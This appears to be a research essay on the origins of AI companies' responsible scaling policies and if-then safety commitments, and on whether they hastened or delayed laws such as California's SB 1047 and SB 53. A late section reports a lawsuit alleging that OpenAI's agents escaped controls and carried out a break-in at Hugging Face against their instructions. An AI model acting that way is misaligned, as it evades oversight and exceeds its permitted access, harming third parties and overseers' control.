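Anthropic named other influences on its policy. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. The policy also refers to "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, and notes that the measures for Anthropic's existing models overlapped with the company's White House commitments. Neither the announcement nor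 the policy's opening acknowledgements mentions the scientists' statements. The version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 has nearly the same credits.

It is unclear how much the British government contributed. In its response to the government, Anthropic wrote that it was heartened by British support for responsible capability scaling and would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Anthropic then wrote that this "motivated the publication" of its own policy, but "this" could refer to either the government's support or Anthropic's own wish for wider adoption.

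The evidence for a common source is better. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to make decisions about training, release and security. Its 21 authors included:

- Yoshua Bengio, who later led the scientists' paper;
- Paul Christiano, who designed the responsible scaling framework;
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic;
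- Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI;
- Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.

Four months before the first policy, Bengio, Christiano and people from all three companies had worked together on the May paper, which laid the groundwork for it. The May and October papers came out of the same discussion, but Bengio was the only one of the October paper's 24 authors who had also co-written the May paper.

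Anthropic's policy would therefore almost certainly have appeared without the October paper. It would probably have appeared without the public statements of March and May too, because ARC Evals was already testing GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities when the pause letter came out. The second judgement is less certain, since the statements may have made Anthropic's leaders act sooner.

The answer also depends on who counts as a scientist. Christiano is an AI researcher, and the policy would probably not have appeared without him or someone like him, but he did not co-author the scientists' October paper.

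### Did the scientists copy the idea?

The scientists made their request a month after ARC Evals published its proposal. Both groups wanted companies to match safeguards to dangerous capabilities in advance and to let outsiders examine the result. ARC Evals' example about biological weapons also has the if-then form.

However, Bengio and colleagues used different terms and cited no source for their request, though their paper cites dozens of other works. They may have borrowed the idea without saying so, or reached it through the same discussions. The final version of their paper cites "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and an ARC Evals study of AI agents' ability to carry out autonomous tasks, so by 2024 they knew some of the work behind the policies.

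The two groups also made the same point about regulation in the same week. The scientists presented company commitments as a stopgap. On 24 October, according to GreaterWrong, Christiano published an essay on responsible scaling policies and regulation. Two days later, ARC Evals edited its proposal to respond to readers who worried that it seemed to offer such policies as a good substitute for regulation. Because so many people were discussing the same question at once, publication dates alone can't show who influenced whom.

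The scientists have a stronger claim to the name "if-then commitments". Their October paper contains the earliest known use of the phrase for AI safety policies. ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's announcement describe the same kind of promise without using the phrase. Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals present its idea, adopted it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and wrote that the term "is due to this paper". His sentence doesn't name the paper, but he very probably meant the scientists'.

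Later writers give different accounts of where the idea came from. Zhang and colleagues write that Karnofsky formalised the general structure of these policies as if-then commitments. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, an essay on LessWrong, credits the *Science* paper with recommending them. Both accounts are true, but a reader of either could easily miss that ARC Evals had described the mechanism first.

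### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The scientists' paper can't have prompted OpenAI's decision to write a framework, though it could have affected the contents. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, eight weeks after the paper, which fits the "cause" explanation, but it had started work earlier. In its update for the British summit, dated 26 October, the same week the paper went online, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was already developing a Preparedness Framework and setting up a team to run it.

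OpenAI also had an older precedent to draw on, the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The first such model was GPT-4, which came out about a week before the pause letter. OpenAI compared the board to responsible scaling policies because the board focused on the most capable systems and on adversarial testing. But the board dealt only with releases, whereas the new framework would also cover development.

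OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) connects the work to the company's voluntary commitments of July 2023. It also recognises other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and links to ARC Evals' proposal. The introduction does not mention the scientists' paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* finds OpenAI's document structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline despite its new terminology. OpenAI said it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms could make models much more capable without a significant increase in scale.

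There is a weak personal link through Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the scientists' paper who was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023. Nothing public indicates that she worked on the framework. When Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained the company's approach to US senators in December 2023, he emphasised what it had learned from releasing models in stages (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*).

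The content of the policies is a better test, because ARC Evals and the scientists asked for somewhat different things. ARC Evals wanted companies to be prepared to pause their own development, whereas the scientists left halts to governments. The first policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included some kind of halt. OpenAI would not develop a model further if its risk remained above "high" after safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level too early.

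Only the scientists asked for a third of research spending, and none of the three companies agreed to that. The companies therefore followed ARC Evals on both points where the requests differed. The spending target is weaker evidence than the halt, because a company could have rejected the target simply because it was expensive. Expense does not explain why companies added a halt that the scientists had not requested from them.

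Google DeepMind has the closest personal link to the scientists' paper. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the company's policy on 17 May. Less than seven months earlier, Anca Dragan had co-authored the scientists' paper as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She might have brought the idea with her, or she might have joined a project that others had started. Allan Dafoe had co-authored the May 2023 paper on evaluations, as had Lewis Ho, who helped write the framework's next version. Google DeepMind therefore had people who knew the idea months before the scientists made their request.

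The date suggests another cause, because Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that the company had been "rushing to get something out" before the summit and would add more detail later. This was only an outsider's guess, but the summit gave the company an obvious reason to publish that week. Its two main rivals had also had policies for months by then.

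OpenAI would probably have published its framework without the scientists. ARC Evals thought in September that more than one developer could realistically adopt such a policy within a few months, and OpenAI was already working on one when the scientists made their request. Google DeepMind's case is less certain because of Dragan, but its earlier research, its rivals' policies and the approaching summit are enough to explain its framework.

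### The policies published after Seoul

Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks published them after the Seoul summit, where governments had obtained a promise to do so and set a deadline. These nine had three published examples to copy. Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments "an important step" towards common standards when it revised its framework in February 2025.

If the scientists contributed to these policies, they probably did so through governments. One possible route was David Krueger, a co-author of the scientists' paper, who was a research director at the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, the year the British government asked companies for their policies. Through him the government had access to the scientists' views, but this doesn't show that officials took the idea from them. ARC Evals' proposal refers readers to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle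 Donelan, the British technology secretary, so officials could have got the idea from ARC Evals or from companies.

The Seoul text has more in common with ARC Evals' proposal than with the scientists' paper. Its signatories promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within their limits, which is the kind of halt ARC Evals wanted. It also uses the term "thresholds", where the scientists wrote of "red-line capabilities". The final version of the scientists' paper appeared in *Science* too late to affect the text, but officials could have read the October version.

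Support for the scientists and government pressure did not always lead a company to publish a framework. Zhipu AI never published one, although its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement and the company had signed the Seoul commitments.

The scientists' phrase did spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as "a key part" of companies' frameworks, but Bengio chairs that report, so its use of his term is weak evidence of wider influence. Karnofsky's use of the phrase is stronger evidence, because he had helped promote a different name for the same idea.

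For this last group, the spread of the scientists' idea reasonably explains a small part of what happened. The scientists gave the idea a clear name and made it easier for a minister to present it as mainstream. The summit, its deadline and the three earlier policies probably mattered more. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence at best, because the people who negotiated the Seoul text would know much more than can be learned from its wording.

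### What else moved the companies?

**Expected regulation** is the explanation with the best support in the documents. Anthropic cited government proposals in its first policy. ARC Evals pointed to interest from Donelan and a California state senator, and presented voluntary policies as practice for later rules. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show early what it considers workable, and Anthropic hoped that its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers".

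Governments had their own reasons to consider regulation. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened fears in Britain that its light-touch approach might be insufficient. The scientists' warnings probably added to this pressure rather than creating it.

When Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, a company could gain a reputation for caution without withdrawing any product. Anthropic could reassure customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude. It compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, and hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete by solving safety problems.

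**Employees.** There is little public evidence that employees pressed reluctant managers to adopt these policies in 2023, but the May 2023 paper shows that company staff helped develop the underlying idea. Managers may also have wanted to keep employees who worried about catastrophic risk, though the companies' documents do not mention this.

Karnofsky wrote in his Carnegie Endowment paper that he had focused on private discussions, including encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. He thanked people from METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for discussions over more than a year. A few such conversations could have mattered more than a public letter with thousands of signatures, but they leave almost no record.

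The scientists' warnings may have influenced companies by making regulation seem more likely, giving worried employees an authority to cite, or making a safety policy better publicity. A company that responded to this general mood would have had no particular paper to credit. The documents are therefore good evidence that the October paper did not directly cause the first policies, but they can't rule out that the statements of 2023 contributed indirectly.

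### Records that would settle more of it

Some of the remaining questions have answers in files that the companies, governments and scientists could release:

- *Dated drafts of Anthropic's policy, with its correspondence with Christiano.* If they had started work before 22 March 2023, the pause letter could not have given them the idea, although it might still have hurried them.
- *The British government's request to companies.* If Anthropic received it before 19 September, the government may have influenced when the company published its policy. If it arrived later, that explanation fails.
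- *Drafts of the scientists' October paper.* If the sentence on if-then commitments first appeared after 26 September, the scientists more probably took the idea from ARC Evals. An earlier date would favour a common source.
- *OpenAI's planning papers from the summer of 2023.* These could show whether the company began its framework because of ARC Evals, its White House commitments or its experience with GPT-4.
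- *Google DeepMind's project records.* These would show whether work on its framework had begun before Dragan arrived.
- *Negotiating drafts of the Seoul commitments.* If officials copied passages from company policies, the scientists' part was probably small. Notes citing the October paper would make it larger.

It would also help to interview those involved, especially Christiano, Dragan and the officials who drafted the British request, and ask what they would have done if the scientists had published nothing. But people tend to remember their part in a success as larger than it was, and those involved in a policy that critics dislike may play theirs down, so a dated draft would be stronger evidence than anyone's recollection.

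## Did voluntary commitments speed up or delay binding law?

The prospect of regulation was one reason companies published safety frameworks, and those frameworks may have affected regulation in turn. The scientists wanted if-then commitments to "bridge the time" until governments acted. By late 2023, the designers of responsible scaling policies were already arguing with critics about whether the policies would speed up or delay binding law.

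### The two hypotheses

Paul Christiano, who did most to design these policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023 that he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. Lawmakers could justify a new rule by pointing to what companies already did, and companies would build up the procedures and experience that a law would need. The idea that AI development might require serious precautions would also gain legitimacy. He considered the policies no substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be poor, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Christiano said that he was no expert on whether the policies would help regulation, and that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder.

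Holden Karnofsky added a political argument in *We're Not Ready*. He would have liked a worldwide pause, but saw no coalition large enough to get one. People who think the danger is remote might still agree that development should stop under certain conditions, and he expected good regulation to be easier to pass once they agreed on this. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, also acknowledged the risk that governments would see companies' policies as sufficient and not regulate, or would write those policies into law and go no further.

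The critics thought outcomes like these were likely. Siméon Campos argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that the policies let companies oversell weak commitments. He wanted them renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a notice that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Leahy and Gabe, who were campaigning to stop the development of human-level AI, wrote that companies used the policies to "safety-wash scaling". When they argued for a stop, people often told them that there was now an acceptable way to continue. A commenter on Christiano's essay predicted "regulatory capture", in which companies would lobby governments to enforce a weak framework of their own design.

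| | If Christiano and Karnofsky were right | If the critics were right |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters of a law say | Companies already do this, so the duty is workable | Little, since companies seem to have the problem in hand |
| What companies lobby for | Laws that resemble their own policies, or stricter ones | No law, or a law that copies their policies |
| How strict the law is | Stricter than the companies' policies | No stricter than the companies' policies |
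| What the public wants | Binding rules with conditions for stopping | Less regulation, because the policies are reassuring |

The hypotheses overlap on laws that copy companies' policies. Such a law would show that voluntary commitments can lead to legislation, and it would also be the kind of law the critics feared.

### California's first attempt

In California, the idea of responsible scaling reached lawmakers before any company had published a policy on it, whereas Christiano's argument suggests that companies would try out a policy first and lawmakers would then copy it. *TIME* reported on Senator Scott Wiener's SB 294 on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published the first such policy. The bill would have required developers to "practice responsible scaling", according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Wiener's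 office. Developers would have had to tell the state which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. A reviewing body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center advised on SB 294, and he endorsed it in the press release because it would let California "hold labs accountable". He was therefore promoting the same idea to companies and legislators simultaneously. That makes it hard to argue that he designed the policies to prevent legislation, although companies could still have used them for that.

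SB 294 was only a statement of intent. The full bill, SB 1047, went through the legislature in 2024, by which time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and put guardrails in place.

Senator Scott Wiener used the companies' promises much as Christiano had hoped a lawmaker would. In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he called the bill a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He made the same argument in an interview with NPR (2024), naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as companies that had already agreed to do the testing.

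At least two of those companies did not accept that the bill merely wrote down their promises:

- **OpenAI** opposed it. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* quotes the letter's warning that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.
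- **Anthropic** first offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. Anthropic wanted the state to give up "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", meaning detailed rules that officials could enforce before anything had gone wrong. It preferred a "deterrence model", which would give developers a reason to write good safety plans themselves.

The legislature gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the amended bill dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, whose guidance Anthropic had considered too rigid for such a young field, and narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic still disliked that another state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, but now saw value in the bill.

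Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Critics had made much the same complaint about voluntary policies.

Democrats on the science committee of the US House of Representatives had a different objection. They wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". METR had presented voluntary policies as a testbed for these methods, but after about a year of voluntary practice, these legislators still did not think the methods were ready for use in law.

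The fate of SB 1047 gives the critics little support, because neither objection to the bill was that companies' promises were good enough. It also shows the limits of the hopeful view. The promises gave Wiener a good argument, but OpenAI fought the bill despite having made such promises.

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations and became law that September. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on each new model. It also protects whistleblowers and, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

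An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill narrower than SB 1047 and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the safety plans. The state required large developers to have safety frameworks, which the companies had invented, but let the developers decide what to put in them.

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. In its announcement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules, but AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". The company had already published a framework voluntarily, so its support for a law requiring competitors to do the same is good evidence for the hopeful view.

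Some of the best evidence that a company with such a policy helped bring about legislation comes from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who opposed both the company and the legislation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". He may have overstated Anthropic's influence, since he was attacking it. His complaint was also the opposite of critics' complaint in 2023 that capture would produce laws that were too weak.

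There is little sign that companies' promises reassured the public. In a poll cited by Transformer, 77% of Californians wanted the government to require companies to test their AI systems for safety and provide a plan for reducing harm.

On strictness, though, SB 53 is close to what the critics predicted. Karnofsky had thought regulation should "almost certainly end up stricter" than companies' own policies, and METR had expected outsiders to push for higher standards. Instead, California's proposals became less strict over two years. SB 294 would have had a public body review each company's plan, and SB 1047 would have required testing and guardrails. SB 53 requires a company to state its plan and follow it. The law adds penalties, incident reports and whistleblower protection, none of which a company can provide for itself, but it doesn't raise the level of safety a plan must reach.

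### Why a vaguer promise is safer for the company

A law can require every company to meet the same safety standard, such as a minimum time for outside testing, or it can require each company to publish its own standard and keep to it. The second kind of law is easier to pass and quicker to adapt, but it can penalise companies that promise more.

Suppose two companies each give outside testers four days with a new model. The first had promised in its framework to give testers ten business days before every release, while the second had written that it "may seek outside input where appropriate". Only the first has broken its framework, and it could be fined up to $1 million under SB 53. It now has a reason to copy the second company's wording.

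The fine alone is too small to explain much of this incentive. Transformer reported in October 2025 that Anthropic projected annualised revenue of $20–26 billion for 2026. At the lower figure, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy would probably harm it far more than the fine by damaging its reputation, and might encourage others to sue.

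It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all loosened promises before the bill became law. Of the large revisions since then, Anthropic's weakened or removed far more than it added, while Meta's added far more than it weakened or removed.

SB 1047 contained a partial remedy for vague safety plans. In its letter on the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that courts would have considered a company's plan when deciding whether it was liable for harm. A vague plan would have been hard to break, but the company could not have used it to show that it had taken proper care. SB 53 dropped this approach and relies mainly on publication.

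Lawmakers could also specify what a framework must contain, as the EU has done, or require outside auditors, as Illinois did in 2026. But they risk choosing badly while the science is young. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) advised lawmakers to encourage companies to keep developing and revising their practices, and not to impose detailed rules yet. That is sensible if companies mostly strengthen their frameworks when they revise them. Under a law like SB 53, they can also weaken them, as long as they follow the new version.

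Stelling and colleagues concluded that the current frameworks work better as internal company tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, but SB 53 relies on them for outside accountability.

### The EU and New York

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, but they must submit them to the EU's AI Office and meet specified criteria for managing risk, according to Stelling and colleagues.

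The framework is plainly borrowed from company practice, but the decision to regulate came earlier. The European Commission set out plans for AI rules in a white paper in February 2020, more than three years before the first responsible scaling policy. The specific rules for the most capable models came later, so companies' policies could have shaped those. The EU is therefore a good example of regulators enacting commitments that companies had already tried, but a poor one of commitments causing regulation.

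New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the act as building on California's SB 53. If that is right, company frameworks influenced the act mostly indirectly, through SB 53, and the act has some of the same weakness. California's law may have done more to shape New York's than any company's policy did.

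In the same press release, from 4 September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked leading developers for a new voluntary commitment. The developers would negotiate an agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and would let third parties verify it. The legislators stressed that this would not replace state, federal or international action. They had more reason than most to worry that voluntary promises would weaken the case for law, but they asked anyway because companies could act sooner than governments.

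### Britain: commitments without a law

Britain is the critics' best example. Its government asked companies for their scaling policies before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and, with South Korea, obtained the Seoul commitments in 2024. The government elected that year promised legislation on the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, record that it had not yet delivered this. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still lists no frontier AI bill.

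Britain had no frontier AI law in 2026. Voluntary commitments may have reduced the pressure for one, but Britain would quite possibly have had no such law even if companies had promised nothing. It had preferred voluntary measures for years before any company had a safety framework, and Ritchie and colleagues trace this preference through several governments. In 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended a voluntary code on telling people when AI makes decisions about them. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to consider guidance or voluntary measures before imposing new burdens. Ministers also wanted AI to bring economic growth.

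Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the group's campaign kept responsible scaling policies out of the final statement of the 2023 Bletchley summit and that even the prime minister avoided the term. If the group is right about its influence, it stopped governments from formally endorsing the policies, but Britain still didn't pass a law in their place.

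### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and noted that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

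The critics had warned of this kind of arrangement, in which the government accepts companies' promises in place of rules. But the administration already disliked AI regulation before the accord, as Sacks's attack on state laws a year earlier shows. Christiano had said that he mostly promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. That seems to have been true of the federal government in September 2026.

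The accord could still delay binding law by weakening the states. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and much of the AI industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws. According to Transformer, supporters could not find even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium on state laws, and would probably need 60 in future. Some companies also wanted more than to avoid new rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed with her bill to give AI companies immunity from civil suits in certain cases.

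A federal law that replaced the state laws with real duties would fit the hopeful view. A law that removed the state laws and left companies with only the accord would be the clearest evidence yet for the critics. Congress appears to have passed neither by December 2026.

### California sues over safety assurances

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The lawsuit suggests that a voluntary promise can have legal force even if no AI law makes it binding.

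Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI misled the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. He argues that this violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. His second main claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Public nuisance is an old legal concept that covers conduct endangering the community, and it doesn't depend on what the company promised.

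Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The office complains that the company has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

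OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. Its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour. He said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

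No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI can argue that it disclosed its failures in unusual detail, and Bonta will have to show that particular assurances were misleading. It is also unclear how well public nuisance law fits an attack that a company's software carried out against its instructions.

If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have less reason to be vague. A company can break its framework under SB 53 only if the framework contains a definite commitment. A deception claim can rest on the overall impression the company gave, so a reassuring but vague statement could be risky too. The safest response would be to say less about safety, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Together, the two laws might push companies towards modest, accurate promises, but they wouldn't ensure that those promises were strong enough.

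### Which hypothesis fits where?

| Place | Outcome | Who sets the standard | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed | Company plans, with state requirements and liability | Neither; lawmakers cited the promises, but the bill failed |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Each company | Christiano and Karnofsky on getting a law; the critics on its strictness |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably each company, largely | As for SB 53, but at second hand |
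| EU, Code of Practice | In use | EU criteria; companies write the frameworks | Christiano and Karnofsky on its form; neither on the decision to regulate |
| Britain | No frontier law | Nobody in law | The critics, weakly |
| US federal government | Voluntary accord | Nobody in law | The critics on the result, but the president opposed regulation anyway |

Voluntary commitments seem to have made it easier to pass laws that require companies to have safety policies. They seem to have done much less to produce laws that set how safe a model must be. This is a reasonable reading of six cases, but the cases can't show what would have happened without the commitments.

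Companies adopted frameworks partly because they expected regulation, which makes it hard to tell whether the commitments affected the law. A place where regulation was already likely would tend to get both, even if the commitments had no effect on the law.

No jurisdiction can serve as a control either, because the same few companies sell their models in California, Britain and the EU, and their frameworks apply everywhere. Differences between these places' laws therefore mostly reflect local politics, such as the EU's earlier start and Newsom's veto. The same people also sometimes worked on both voluntary commitments and legislation, as Christiano did with SB 294, so without responsible scaling policies California might not have had that bill either.

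Critics can fairly say that the most important effect of voluntary commitments would be invisible, because legislators might have considered a stricter law or a moratorium if nobody had been able to offer conditional policies as a middle way in 2023. Supporters can reply that legislators might have drafted nothing at all. Private records could narrow the disagreement. The critics would have a much stronger case if lobbyists repeatedly told officials that a company's framework made a bill unnecessary. Evidence that officials drafted their rules from company frameworks because they had no other model would instead strengthen Christiano and Karnofsky's case.
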